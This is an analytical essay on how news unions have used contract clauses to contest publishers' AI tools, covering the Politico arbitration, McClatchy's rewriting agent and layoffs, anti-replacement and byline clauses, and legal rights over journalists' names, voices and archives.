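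The arbitrator must have read "newsgathering" broadly to find a breach of this clause. The union's statements tend to leave the word out, which makes his task look easier than it was. CWA, the parent union, wrote that Politico had launched technology "to perform tasks without human oversight", as if the clause applied to every task. A union that wants protection that broad would do better to write a clause covering anything the company publishes or sells as journalism.

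### What counts as human oversight

Politico's engineers worked on both tools, and its product team corrected some of the errors that journalists pointed out. For example, the team fixed a Report-Builder output that referred to the "potential overturning" of Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had already overturned in 2022, as Politico had been first to report it would. MediaPost writes that the live tool, known internally as LETO, was under editorial control but updated so quickly that editors could barely keep up.

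The arbitrator found that Politico published the live summaries without human editing and that Report-Builder had no editorial review. He evidently did not think that engineers could provide the oversight the contract required. That seems right, because an engineer can change how a tool behaves in general but sees very few of the reports it writes. The product team could correct the tool's answer about abortion law for later subscribers, but this would not help a subscriber who had already put the wrong answer in a memo.

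Politico's handling of errors after publication did not satisfy the arbitrator either. It took down the post with the misspelt name without telling readers. In a statement on the day of the hearing, the PEN Guild (2025) said that the company had "quietly removed" errors, while its summary of the award says that Politico did not correct them. Both can be true, because a newsroom correction tells readers what was wrong, while deleting a post leaves anyone who has already read it misinformed. Oversight clauses rarely deal with this, and employers may resist when unions ask. In its contract talks in Washington state, McClatchy declined to set a policy on correcting errors in AI-generated work, CJR reports.

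The arbitrator didn't have to decide how much editing would have been enough, because there was none before publication. An editor who glances at each summary for two seconds is reviewing them in some sense, and so is one who reads every tenth summary, much as AP did with its automated earnings reports. Politico might have won on Live Summaries if it had assigned a single editor to approve the posts, even one with too many to read properly. A union can prevent that argument by specifying in the contract that an editor must approve each item before publication and have time to check it.

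Such a clause would have been nearly impossible for Report-Builder to meet, because it wrote a different report for each request and delivered it immediately. Subscribers presumably liked it for that reason. If an editor had to read every report first, subscribers might have to wait until the next morning, and Politico could have a journalist write the report instead.

### Editorial standards outside the newsroom

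Politico's most ambitious argument was that the newsroom's standards did not apply to Report-Builder. Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, testified that the tool sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff didn't review its reports. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) reports that when the union's side showed him faulty output and asked whether he would publish it on Politico's website, he conceded that it did "not reflect reality". MediaPost quotes him as adding, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article."

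Schatz's argument is circular. Under it, the reports needed no review because they were outside the newsroom, and they were outside the newsroom because Politico's editors did not review them. A publisher could then escape any oversight clause by asking its engineers to build the tool and telling its editors to stay away from it. The contract's wording also weakens Schatz's argument, since it covers AI that "Politico or its employees" use, and Politico includes its product team.

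The journalists' contract cannot reasonably be expected to govern every AI tool, such as a chatbot that helps subscribers reset their passwords. Report-Builder was much closer to journalism, because it sold policy information under Politico's name and cited its reporters as the authority. Live Summaries was closer still, because its posts appeared on the homepage next to ordinary stories and most readers had no reason to think that different standards applied to them.

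The arbitrator held both products to newsroom standards and cited their errors as evidence that they fell short. He called some of Report-Builder's material "erroneous and even absurd", according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. In the best-known example, a staff member asked the tool what two nonexistent groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying Congress about. The tool replied that the weavers were worried about a data privacy proposal and that the plumbers supported a bill to exempt tips from tax.

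These examples are not very representative. The question about the basket weavers was meant to trick the tool, and few paying subscribers would have asked it. The union chose which errors to present, and no error rate has been published for either tool, so there is no way to tell how often subscribers got a bad report. Wittenberg's question about oil policy is better evidence because a lobbyist might well have asked the same thing.

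One error in the evidence on Live Summaries is more debatable. The union objected that a summary contained the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars. Merchant reported a similar problem with "illegal immigrants", a term Vance used in the debate and the tool repeated word for word. Newspapers often print a politician's loaded phrase if they make clear who said it. A summary that repeats the phrase without attribution presents it as Politico's own wording, a difference a sub-editor would have caught quickly.

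### The negotiated remedy

The arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract but left the two sides to negotiate a remedy. Arbitrators often do this, and they usually keep the power to set the remedy themselves if the talks fail, which gives both sides a reason to settle. The negotiations took almost six months. On 22 May 2026 the union, PEN Guild, announced in *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* that Politico would close Report-Builder and would not bring back Live Summaries.

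This is probably more than the union could have got from the arbitrator. For a breach of a notice clause, he might have ordered Politico to withdraw the tools, give 60 days' notice and bargain, after which it could have relaunched them. Politico may have given up so much because Report-Builder could not work with an editor in the loop. It may also have cared less about a tool that summarised one publisher's archive, since by May 2026 any good chatbot could do something similar with articles a subscriber gave it.

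The dispute took 21 months from first grievance to settlement. Report-Builder was available for at least 14 of those months, including those after the arbitrator found that it broke the contract. The union has not announced any payment to its members. No journalist had lost a job or wages because of the tools, so it is hard to see what an arbitrator would have compensated.

Politico still favoured AI after the case. Semafor's *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP* reports that Mathias Döpfner, the chief executive of Politico's owner, Axel Springer, told its staff in early 2026 that news organisations that don't embrace AI will almost certainly be left behind. *How Politico has boosted AI innovation by moving to one headless CMS* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that by September Politico was moving to new publishing software, partly to innovate faster. The company can still introduce as many tools as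 it likes if it follows the contract.

### What the award means for other newsrooms

The award binds only the employer and the union whose contract gave the arbitrator his authority. The PEN Guild called it an important precedent for the American news industry, but it is not a precedent in the legal sense, and other arbitrators can find it persuasive or ignore it. Because most awards are private, it is difficult to find out whether anyone has relied on this one.

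The dispute at McClatchy is the most likely to test the Politico ruling's influence. The unions' grievances there over the content scaling agent are based on clauses requiring notice of major technological change. Unions at the Idaho Statesman and several papers in Washington state have filed grievances too, according to CJR. An arbitrator would have to decide whether the tool is a "major" change, a word that doesn't appear in the account of Politico's notice clause. The Politico finding on human oversight would help these unions less, because McClatchy says a person reviews each AI version before publication.

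Unions can also cite the award in negotiations to show that AI clauses have real consequences. Employers can refuse to sign one for the same reason. At The New York Times, management struck out or altered most of the union's AI proposals on 27 April 2026, including a requirement for human oversight of all AI use. Yet the newspaper's editorial principles already prohibit generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review. Its managers told the union they needed flexibility as the technology changed. Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, told CJR that his organisation does not see a contract as "a useful vehicle to make any explicit guarantees" about AI.

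The Times and ProPublica may intend to have people check everything, but they are unwilling to let an arbitrator decide whether they have. That is understandable after Politico's experience, although neither employer has cited the case as a reason. CBS and VTDigger, a small news site in Vermont, were more willing, and both agreed to contracts with AI protections that spring.

Most American journalists can't use these union contract protections. Only about one in six belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited by CJR.

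### An accurate tool introduced with full notice

Politico made the union's case easy by giving no notice and publishing obvious mistakes. Suppose it announces a much better version of Live Summaries 60 days before the next convention, one that makes fewer mistakes than the journalists who used to write the summaries. It answers the union's questions, offers training and turns down a request to drop the tool. The talks end without agreement, and Politico launches the tool on day 61.

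If Politico had given the full 60 days' notice and negotiated in good faith, the union would almost certainly have lost on notice, because the clause requires nothing more. The award's most quoted line would have been of little use to the union either. The arbitrator wrote that AI "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output", by which he meant accuracy and reliability, and he limited the remark to the way Politico had used AI. Even if someone had disproved the remark within a year, the result of the case would have been the same, because Politico's duty to give notice did not depend on how good the tools were.

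The oversight clause has no exception for accurate software, so Politico would still break the contract if it published the new summaries without any human review, even if every word were correct. But the union would find it harder to get a strong remedy without errors to show, and an arbitrator might only tell Politico to assign an editor.

The main issue is then how much that editor would have to read. If the tool writes 200 summaries in an evening and gets one wrong, an editor who checks 20 at random has a one-in-ten chance of seeing the mistake. But if each summary takes 30 seconds to read, one person could read all 200 in an hour and 40 minutes. Politico could therefore review every summary for a live event, and a union would have a good argument that the contract requires it.

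The product that Politico began testing in November 2026 would be even harder for the union to challenge. Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools* reports that the product lets a small group of energy subscribers reach Politico's reporting from inside Claude, ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. Because another company's AI writes the answers from Politico's articles, Schatz's argument that the output is not Politico's journalism would be much stronger here than it was for Report-Builder. "AI technology used by Politico" may also not cover an assistant that the subscriber has chosen and pays for. The risk to reporters is much the same, since the assistant can still misstate their work and cite them as the source. Politico's editors cannot see the answers, so they can check only the articles.

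## Contract clauses that forbid replacing staff with AI

Politico's union won its case without having to show that anyone had lost a job. Protecting jobs requires a different kind of clause, which American newsrooms have been negotiating since 2023. CWA counts 58 NewsGuild contracts with some language on AI. The clauses on job loss differ mainly in what the union has to prove. Some require it to show why the employer laid people off, while others require it to show only that software now does their work, or that the software did something the contract prohibits.

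### Layoffs "as a result of" AI

Ziff Davis, the digital publisher that owns Mashable, PCMag and Lifehacker, agreed to the best-known clause in July 2024. CWA's *Ziff Davis Creators Guild (ZDCG) 2024 Contract Negotiations on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the clause, which bars the company from laying off anyone in the bargaining unit (the workers the union negotiates for) "as a result of the implementation of Generative AI technology" and from using generative AI to reduce their base salary.

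Nieman Lab (2024) reported that no NewsGuild contract had previously included an outright ban on AI layoffs. Digiday reported that the union at the publisher Future had announced "protection from layoffs due to AI" the previous December.

Ziff Davis's negotiators said the company had no plans for new AI tools, but they wanted to keep the right to introduce them without the union's agreement. The company conceded after 92% of the bargaining unit pledged to strike on Amazon Prime Day, when its sites earn commission on about 100 shopping articles. The union announced the deal the day before the sale began.

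To win under this wording, a union would normally have to show that the layoff would not have happened without the tool. The Supreme Court read the similar phrase "results from" that way in a criminal case, Burrage v. United States (2014), but an arbitrator doesn't have to follow that reading. If the invented newspaper that cut five of its ten sub-editors after buying a tool would have cut two anyway, it has broken its promise to three people, and the union must work out which three. If the contract requires the newspaper to lay off its newest staff first, the two most junior would have lost their jobs anyway and the other three have a claim.

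The employer can also rely on the word "implementation." If it lays people off in September and introduces its tool in January, it can argue that the tool cannot have caused the layoffs. The union would then need evidence that the company was already planning the tool in September.

The definition of generative AI also matters, particularly for sub-editors. The Ziff Davis contract excludes "existing technologies", such as spelling and grammar checkers, from its definition. A publisher might claim that a new AI copy editor is just a better grammar checker, though the exclusion is hard to apply to software that did not exist in 2024.

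Other employers have agreed to slightly different tests. CJR reports that ABC News promised not to lay off current employees due to the use of generative AI. The promise leaves ABC free not to replace people who quit. AP accepted a broader rule for its technical support staff. Their contract forbids the company to use generative AI to "enable" a layoff or the loss of a position, according to the News Media Guild's *Summary of Changes Technology Unit* (2024). If AP laid off a technician to save money and a chatbot took over the technician's calls, AI would not be the reason for the layoff, but it would arguably have enabled it. The rule also covers positions, so it could apply if AP closes a vacancy because a chatbot can do the work.

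### What the word "directly" adds

The union at the Sacramento Bee ratified a contract with AI provisions in February 2026. Ariane Lange told Columbia Journalism Review that under the contract, implementing AI cannot directly lead to layoffs. She said the word "directly" leaves the company a lot of room.

A newspaper would most clearly breach such a clause if it bought a tool to write school sports results and dismissed the reporter who used to write them. The parent company might instead spend heavily on AI products and pay for them by cutting every newsroom's budget, which leads to the reporter's layoff. The reporter would still have a job if the company had not bought the AI, so a union might win if the clause covers layoffs "as a result of" AI. It would probably lose if the clause covers only layoffs caused "directly" by AI, because the budget cut comes between the AI and the layoff.

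An employer could argue that a clause against replacing staff with AI never applies, because a manager always makes the decision to lay someone off. This argument should fail, because arbitrators generally prefer a reading that gives each clause some effect. They would more likely require the union to show that the tool took over the tasks of the person who lost the job.

McClatchy, which owns the Bee, tried to add a similar qualifier in its talks with the unions in Washington state and Idaho. The unions' draft required a person to direct and review any content that "is created by Generative AI", in a sentence almost identical to one in the Ziff Davis contract. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026), McClatchy sent the draft back with the sentence crossed out and "substantially" suggested before "created". With that word in the contract, the unions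 would have had to prove how much of each article the software wrote.

### Clauses about who does the work

The New Republic, a political magazine, agreed that its staff may use generative AI as "a complementary tool" but not as "a primary tool" for creating editorial work. The NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* reports that under the contract AI may not result in layoffs, fill vacant positions or reduce pay. The rule on vacancies covers cases where an employee leaves voluntarily and software takes over the work, which the Ziff Davis wording does not cover.

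The contract at the Idaho Statesman and four McClatchy papers in Washington state bars the company from using AI to replace staff or reduce their hours, KNKX's *Pacific Northwest newspapers secure contract with McClatchy* (2026) reports. It also bars AI from doing bargaining unit work "without direct oversight from union journalists", according to The STAND's *Workers at five PNW newspapers ratify contract* (2026). To prove a violation of the oversight rule, the union has to show that the work belonged to its members, that AI is doing it and that no member oversaw it. The company's motive does not matter. Because the contract specifies union journalists, approval by a manager or an engineer is not enough. Politico's union had to argue that point before an arbitrator.

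Management at The Seattle Times has offered less. By 30 September 2026, when staff picketed, management had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories. The union wanted a guarantee that AI would not replace any newsroom job, and said copy editors and photographers had no protection (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI*). In May, the union reported that management had rejected its proposals on AI layoffs and argued that "journalism doesn't mean journalists" (The STAND).

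The Seattle Times terms would be fairly easy to enforce, because the union would only have to show that AI had written a story or interviewed someone. The two sides might still argue over whether a 200-word summary is a story. But a sub-editor replaced by software would have no claim under these terms, even though production work is among the easiest in a newsroom to automate.

| Rule | Employer | What the union has to prove | Job loss it probably misses |
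|---|---|---|---|
| No layoffs "as a result of" generative AI | Ziff Davis | The layoff would not have happened without the tool | A vacancy left unfilled |
| AI may not "directly" lead to layoffs | Sacramento Bee | The tool took over the tasks of the person laid off | Cuts that pay for AI elsewhere in the company |
| AI may not "enable" a layoff or the loss of a position | AP, technical support | AI lets the employer manage without the person | Work that nobody does any more |
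| AI may not replace staff, or do union work without union oversight | Idaho Statesman and four Washington papers | AI has taken a member's place, or does members' work without their oversight | Work that nobody does any more |
| AI may not interview sources or write stories | The Seattle Times (agreed in talks) | AI did one of these things | Sub-editors' and photographers' jobs |

### McClatchy's contracts and the September layoffs

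The Washington and Idaho unions announced on 29 June 2026 that their members had ratified the new three-year contract. It covered 52 people and followed more than a year of talks and a one-day strike. Besides the AI rules, it included raises of 7.2% to 15.5% over its term. Jack Belcher, a Bellingham Herald reporter, called the AI language "pretty good" and the whole deal "a rough compromise" in Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026).

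Staff at the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania had no union when McClatchy introduced its rewriting tool, but they organised in May. In August they ratified a contract that covers eight workers and includes AI protections, according to The NewsGuild's *Centre Daily Times journalists of Central Pennsylvania win first contract*.

On 10 September, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised workers at 17 publications, about 40% of its workers in the NewsGuild, according to The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). The Miami Herald lost 20 unionised journalists and five managers, roughly a quarter of its newsroom. The Idaho Statesman lost ten journalists and three editors, more than half of its newsroom (Luchetta and Oppie, *McClatchy lays off more than half of Idaho Statesman newsroom*, 2026), leaving nine people. The union there lost ten of its 22 members, according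 to Columbia Journalism Review. The four Washington papers lost seven reporters between them. The Centre Daily Times lost three of its five news reporters within weeks of ratifying its contract.

None of this necessarily broke the new contracts, which restrict the use of AI but do not guarantee a set number of jobs. Something similar happened at CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom in California. The NewsGuild's *A hard-fought first contract victory at Calmatters, followed by layoffs* describes how staff ratified a first contract with AI safeguards on 10 March and layoffs followed almost immediately.

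In reply to a formal information request from the Idaho union, McClatchy said that inability to pay wages was not behind the layoffs, Mills Rodrigo reports. This answer may be partly tactical. Under NLRB v. Truitt (1956), an employer that says in contract talks that it can't afford a union's demands can be made to show the union its accounts, so companies' lawyers tend to avoid the claim. A company that can afford its reporters may also still cut them to raise profits, with or without AI. But the answer makes it harder for McClatchy to tell an arbitrator later that it had no choice.

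Bryan Clark, a laid-off Idaho Statesman columnist, said that using AI to make up for the lost journalists would clearly violate the contract, and that if McClatchy tried, "we're going to be at the arbitration table very quickly". Mills Rodrigo's report of 8 October mentions no grievances except those the unions had filed when the rewriting tool arrived, and no union appears to have announced a grievance over the layoffs.

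### What the unions would have to prove if AI filled the gap

Suppose that in January 2027 a McClatchy paper starts publishing AI-written reports on city council meetings, based on recordings. A reporter laid off in September used to cover those meetings.

Under the Idaho contract, the union could compare the reporter's old stories with the new ones. If no union member oversaw the new ones, McClatchy has broken the contract. If McClatchy assigned one of the remaining reporters to check them, the union would have to rely on the ban on replacing staff. McClatchy would say that it let the reporter go months earlier for other reasons and replaced nobody. The union could answer that "replace" ordinarily describes who does the work now, regardless of why the last person left. A hospital replaces a surgeon who retires, for example. The union seems to have the better argument, but an arbitrator could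 disagree.

On the same facts, the Sacramento Bee's union would have to link the September decision to the tool. It could ask for planning documents, test records and any budget that lists the software next to salary savings. The layoff announcement would not help, because in it executives said they remained "deeply committed to local journalism", as Mills Rodrigo reports.

The reason the company gave at the time may be the most useful evidence. An investigative reporter in Tacoma was told that readers didn't care about the work, according to The NewsGuild. If McClatchy said the same about council coverage and then paid for software to produce it, its reason would look doubtful.

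Under the Ziff Davis wording, the union could try to prove that McClatchy cut reporters across the chain to pay for AI, without having to show that the tool does one reporter's tasks. Under the Seattle Times terms, publishing the AI reports would be a breach even if nobody had lost a job, but the arbitrator would probably only order the paper to stop publishing them. If the union won under a layoff clause, the reporter would usually get the job back with lost wages.

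The Idaho wording also makes it easier for the union to file a grievance on time. If the layoff itself is the breach, the deadline may pass before any AI article appears, unless the contract counts the time from the day the union learned the facts. If the breach is AI doing members' work, the union can file when that happens.

A newspaper's website may publish a lot of AI content without AI taking over any reporter's beat. Mills Rodrigo cites an analysis that found AI-generated content made up as much as 20% of the articles on the Miami Herald and Kansas City Star sites. An increase in that share would be weak evidence that AI had taken over reporters' work, because layoffs alone can raise it. For example, a paper that publishes 80 human stories and 20 AI stories a week has an AI share of 20%. If it lays off half its reporters and publishes 40 human stories, the share rises to 33% with no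 additional AI stories. To show that AI took over the reporters' beats, the union would need counts of AI and human stories by subject, from before and after the layoffs.

McClatchy also owns Trend Hunter, which produces AI-powered reports on consumer trends, and articles by Trend Hunter's staff appear across the newspapers' sites. If these articles replace local news on the homepage, McClatchy can argue that union members never did that work. None of these clauses applies if nobody covers city hall at all, which staff in Tacoma fear will happen.

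AI may not take over the laid-off reporters' work, either. In 2025 the Miami Herald hired an "AI-assisted reporter" to oversee AI-produced material. A colleague told Mills Rodrigo that by July 2026 this person was simply reporting on real estate.

### Discipline and severance

An employer could also reduce its staff by dismissing people for a chatbot's errors. The Washington and Idaho contract prevents McClatchy from disciplining members for such errors, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The company also can't force reporters to use AI, and it can't set production quotas in performance reviews (Boise State Public Radio's *After yearlong union bargaining, Idaho Statesman news team reaches deal* (2026)). The ban on quotas makes the protection from discipline more useful, since a reporter with too many summaries to check will miss more errors.

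The contract is hard to apply when a reporter approves an AI summary that contains a wrong name. The company could argue that it is punishing the reporter for careless checking, not for the chatbot's mistake. The union's best answer is that the contract was meant for this case, because most chatbot errors reach readers only after someone has missed them. A reporter who never opened the summary would be much harder to defend. The NewsGuild considers training especially important at newsrooms where staff can be disciplined for improper use of AI, and many contracts require it.

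Some contracts let employers use AI to eliminate jobs but, according to the NewsGuild, require them to offer affected staff either a transfer to another role with training or enhanced severance. For someone earning $52,000, the minimum for current staff in the Washington and Idaho contract, three extra months' pay would cost the employer $13,000. The employer would recover that in three months of saved salary, so severance of this size compensates the worker but does little to protect the job.

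Employers commonly ask workers to waive legal claims in return for severance. Technical support staff at AP have to sign such a waiver, but it exempts grievances filed on time, so they can accept severance and still ask an arbitrator to rule that AI enabled the layoff. Workers whose waivers have no such exception may have to choose between severance and a grievance.

### The New York printers' agreement of 1974

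Newspaper unions have bargained over automation before. In the early 1970s, skilled printers in New York still set type in hot metal, work that computers were about to make mostly unnecessary. Their union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, had shown its strength in a 114-day newspaper strike in 1962–63. In 1974 its president, Bertram Powers, agreed to let The New York Times and the Daily News automate typesetting as they wished. In return, the newspapers guaranteed about 1,800 printers work until retirement and offered them incentives to leave early.

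A printer only had to be on the list of people with a guarantee, and did not have to prove why a job had disappeared. The Times set its last edition in hot metal in July 1978, and many printers moved to pasting up pages. As they retired, the publishers had no need to replace them. The agreement protected the people who held the jobs in 1974 while the occupation died out. The national union merged into CWA in the 1980s.

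The guarantee of lifetime work could also be cancelled if the employer went bankrupt and a court agreed. The Daily News went bankrupt in 1991, and its prospective buyer, Mortimer Zuckerman, would not take on the printers' contract. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the paper to cancel the contract, finding that the union had rejected a compromise without good cause.

No McClatchy union has won anything comparable. The printers could stop several large and profitable newspapers from appearing, and the expected savings from automation were large enough to share. Reporters at a small regional paper have less power to stop publication, especially if the company can fill the website with material from elsewhere.

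### Whether publishers can afford such promises

Publishers object that a contract clause doesn't provide the money to pay salaries. The Daily News case supports this objection, and McClatchy went through bankruptcy in 2020. A ban on replacement can also have a perverse result. Under the Idaho contract, McClatchy is free to stop covering a city council, but it can't use software to cover the council unless a union journalist oversees the work. A publisher could fairly say that readers would be better off with an imperfect AI report than with nothing.

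Tyson Evans of ProPublica told CJR that promises in a contract lasting several years are risky because it is too soon to know how the tools will develop. ProPublica prefers to rely on its own AI policy, but Mark Olalde of its union told Poynter that the policy does not address job protection.

The unions reply that most of these clauses leave an employer free to cut jobs when it runs out of money. Ziff Davis, for example, can still lay people off if advertising falls. Its union also argued that current managers' assurances would be worth little if the owners or the strategy changed. If a company has no plans to replace staff with AI, it gives up little by promising not to. At McClatchy, the unions can also point out that the company denied that the layoffs were due to an inability to pay.

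The objection that publishers can't afford these clauses is therefore strong against a lifetime guarantee but weak against a clause limited to AI. It has intermediate force against the Idaho clause, which can require a publisher to keep paying for oversight even after its revenue has fallen. Some papers have so few union journalists left that the oversight requirement may limit how much AI content McClatchy can publish there.

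These clauses bind only employers that have signed them. As introduced in early 2026, New York's proposed FAIR News Act would bar news employers, including those without unionized newsrooms, from dismissing journalists or cutting their pay because of generative AI. Courts would then have to decide whether AI was the cause of a dismissal or pay cut, as arbitrators do under the Ziff Davis contract.

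## Control over a journalist's name, voice and past work

A clause against replacing staff with AI doesn't stop a publisher from reusing work its journalists have already produced. When McClatchy laid off reporters in September 2026, it kept their articles. An employer may want to reuse an article's text, its byline (the line naming the writer) or the journalist's voice or likeness, or to train an AI model on the archive of past work. Owning one of these does not mean owning the others. Kathy Vetter of McClatchy was right that its staff reporters' stories belong to the company under American law, but owning the stories doesn't determine whose name the company may put on a new version.

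### Who owns what by default

The table gives the usual position when no contract deals with the question, and what a contract can change.

| | United States | United Kingdom | France | What a contract can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text by staff | Employer | Employer | Journalist is the author, but the employer gets the rights for its own title | Staff can keep some rights |
| Text by freelancers | Freelancer | Freelancer | As for staff if they count as professional journalists, otherwise the freelancer | Freelancers can sell or license their rights |
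| Byline | No general right to be named | No right to be named in newspapers and magazines | Right to be named | It can add a right to a byline or to refuse one, but can't remove the French right |
| Voice or likeness | The person, mainly against commercial use | No single right | The person | The person can license it for agreed uses |
| Archive as training material | Whoever owns the text | Whoever owns the text | Employer needs the journalists' agreement to license it to others | It can permit, forbid or put a price on AI training |

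Until August 1989, British law gave a newspaper only the right to publish its staff's articles in newspapers and magazines, and the journalists kept all other rights. A publisher that wants to license articles from the 1970s to an AI company may therefore still need permission from former staff or their heirs.

In France, a 2009 law automatically gives the employer the right to use a journalist's work in the publication the journalist writes for, in print or online. Uses outside that publication and its sister publications require extra pay and the journalist's express consent, given individually or through a collective agreement. Licensing the archive to an AI company seems to require both.

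British law does not entitle newspaper journalists to a byline, but it lets anyone object to being named as the author of something they didn't write. American states have a "right of publicity", which lets people control the commercial use of their identity, including their voice. British broadcasters have to combine claims under data protection law, performers' rights in recordings and passing off (misleading customers by trading on someone else's reputation). After David Attenborough discovered that someone had cloned his voice for partisan American news bulletins, an expert told The Guardian that there was "very little" Attenborough could do, according to the Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy*. French law treats the voice as part of a person's personality. Since 2024 it has also made it a crime to publish an AI imitation of someone's words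 or image without consent, unless the imitation is obvious or labelled.

### How McClatchy's tool reworks a reporter's story

Editors can use McClatchy's content scaling agent to turn one or more published articles into new versions for chosen audiences. The company owns its staff's text, so it doesn't need their permission unless a contract requires it. The tool's start page labels the reporter's finished work a "research draft", TheWrap reports.

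CapRadio reports that in Ariane Lange's example, the tool would rewrite a school district story for parents. In an invented case of this kind, the original story reports that the district will close two schools, and gives equal space to officials' estimate of the savings and a teacher's reasons for doubting it. An editor chooses parents as the audience and asks for 300 words. The new version starts with the closing dates and bus routes and keeps the officials' estimate, but leaves out the teacher.

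Every fact in that version comes from the original, so McClatchy's claim to its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts" (Setty, 2026) would be true in this case. But the reporter could still reasonably consider the new version misleading, and readers would blame whoever's name was on it.

McClatchy has commercial reasons to use reporters' names. Eric Nelson, its vice president of local news, told staff in March 2026 that names show "authority" to Google, whose algorithm changes have cost publishers a lot of traffic. Vetter argued at the same meeting that crediting AI plays down the effort behind the original reporting. Vetter has a point, because readers should know who did the reporting. But a normal byline also implies that the reporter wrote this version and stands by it. The Miami Herald's label, "based on original work by", credits the reporter without implying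 either.

The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania first ran the AI tool's stories under a generic AI byline. In February 2026 McClatchy began putting real reporters' names on them, and by late April some of the paper's journalists were discussing a union, according to NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*. In April McClatchy also stopped automatically adding an AI notice to the explainers written to rank well on Google. Journalists now have to add the notice themselves, and if they forget, readers see only a byline.

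### What the right to withhold a byline covers

Many American newspaper contracts had byline clauses long before generative AI. At the Modesto Bee, another McClatchy paper, the company may not use an employee's byline if the employee makes an "advance protest", but requests to remove one must be "for professional reasons only" (Pacific Media Workers Guild's *Modesto Agreement 2024 2026* (2024)).

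The Sacramento Bee's contract has a similar clause. On 27 March 2026, 31 of the union's 35 members used it to withhold their names from everything the tool produced, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. The paper's executive editor, Chris Fusco, agreed on 1 April not to add their bylines. He could have argued that reporters must object to each story separately. That rule would have made the right nearly useless, because an editor can produce a new version at any time and the reporter may not see it before publication.

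"Professional reasons" clearly covers worries about accuracy or credibility. It probably doesn't cover removing bylines to press for higher pay, so a union in Modesto would need to keep an AI protest separate from a wage dispute. The Guardian's American contract has no such limit. It also requires managers to tell employees about "substantive changes in material submitted" before publication (News Media Guild (2025)). A union could argue that an AI version is a substantive change, while the company would call it a new article. Under the contract, nobody has to "write, process or prepare" material in a way that distorts facts, so an editor could refuse to publish the misleading school story.

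A byline clause protects only a reporter's name. Vetter told McClatchy staff that if reporters withhold their bylines, the company will still publish AI versions of their work without crediting them, according to TheWrap. According to CJR, reporters at the Idaho Statesman feared that without their names on AI stories they would fall behind in page views, which managers track. The unions at The New York Times and EdSource want a right to remove a byline when the publisher has used AI without the reporter's knowledge or consent. The union at the publisher Future already has a clause against "byline misuse" on articles made with generative AI, according to Digiday.

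Freelancers usually can't rely on these clauses. The Modesto agreement, for example, expressly excludes outside contractors, so a freelancer who wants the same right has to negotiate it individually.

### The Ohio protest over a chatbot on the page

On 28 October 2026, unionised journalists at the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier in Ohio began a 14-day byline protest that included general election day. The papers' owner, USA Today Co, had added a chatbot called DeeperDive to their websites. NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026) announced that the journalists would withhold their names from stories featuring the chatbot.

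DeeperDive answers readers' questions and summarises coverage. Taboola, an advertising-technology company, built it to draw on the newsrooms' own material (CJR). Gannett, now USA Today Co, promised readers "trusted answers" in *USA TODAY Deploys Taboola’s DeeperDive AI Answer Engine for all Audiences*. The union says the tool has invented facts, and that in October it replaced a murder suspect's name with that of the reporter covering the case. A single error wouldn't show how often the tool fails, but this one could seriously harm the reporter, who might have a libel claim. A private person suing for libel in the United States generally has to prove at least negligence, which would be easier if the company kept the tool running after learning that it made such mistakes.

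Reporters in Sacramento took their names off articles that software had written, while reporters in Ohio took theirs off their own stories because of the chatbot summary that appeared alongside. The company could argue that a byline clause covers objections to the story but not to the rest of the page. The union would answer that readers see the page as a whole, and that the chatbot presents its summary as the newsroom's reporting. The union seems to have the better case if its contract, like the Modesto one, requires only a professional reason for removing a byline.

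The journalists also said DeeperDive broke the company's rule that a person must check computer-generated content before publication. A person can hardly check a chatbot's answers if readers get them immediately, as Politico found with Report-Builder. But the union can't take a breach of the rule to arbitration if the rule appears only in a company policy. The byline clause let the Ohio journalists act without waiting for an arbitrator.

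### A dismissed freelancer's name on AI articles

Ben Touati, a writer living in Stockholm, began working for Clickout Media's German operation in January 2024. According to Waugh (2026), in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline*, AI-written articles appeared under his name for several days after the company made him redundant. The articles are still online under someone else's name. Touati called it a "slap in the face". Clickout said it uses AI "in tandem with human checks and edits", but this doesn't explain why it used his name.

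Touati's claims would rest on the false statement that he wrote the AI-generated articles. Copyright in the articles would not help him, because he owned none of the text. It is uncertain which country's law applies, because the company is registered in Britain, he lives in Sweden and the work was for Germany.

In Britain, the clearest claim for a writer whose name appeared on such articles would be false attribution. The politician Alan Clark won such a case in 1998 after the Evening Standard published spoof diaries under his name and photograph, even though the paper also named the real author. The writer doesn't have to be famous or prove lost income. Clickout could argue that the law covers only false attribution of a "work", and that text without a human author isn't one. That defence would be awkward for a publisher because it implies that anyone may copy the articles.

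German law also protects people against having words they never wrote attributed to them. Under European data protection law, Touati could argue that his name was personal data and that Clickout had used it inaccurately. He could demand compensation for distress and a correction, which the change of byline has largely achieved. Exemptions for journalism might defeat the claim, although they fit genuine reporting better than they fit a false byline.

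In France, a journalist's right to be named applies to work they actually wrote, so a journalist in Touati's position would probably rely on the general protection of a person's name.

American law gives journalists less protection against an ordinary newspaper, because publicity laws generally don't cover news. A claim against Clickout would be easier. Waugh describes a business that buys publications and earns money from casino links, so a court could see a real journalist's name there as a sales aid. The writer could also sue for libel if the articles were bad enough to damage their reputation, though in England they would have to show serious harm.

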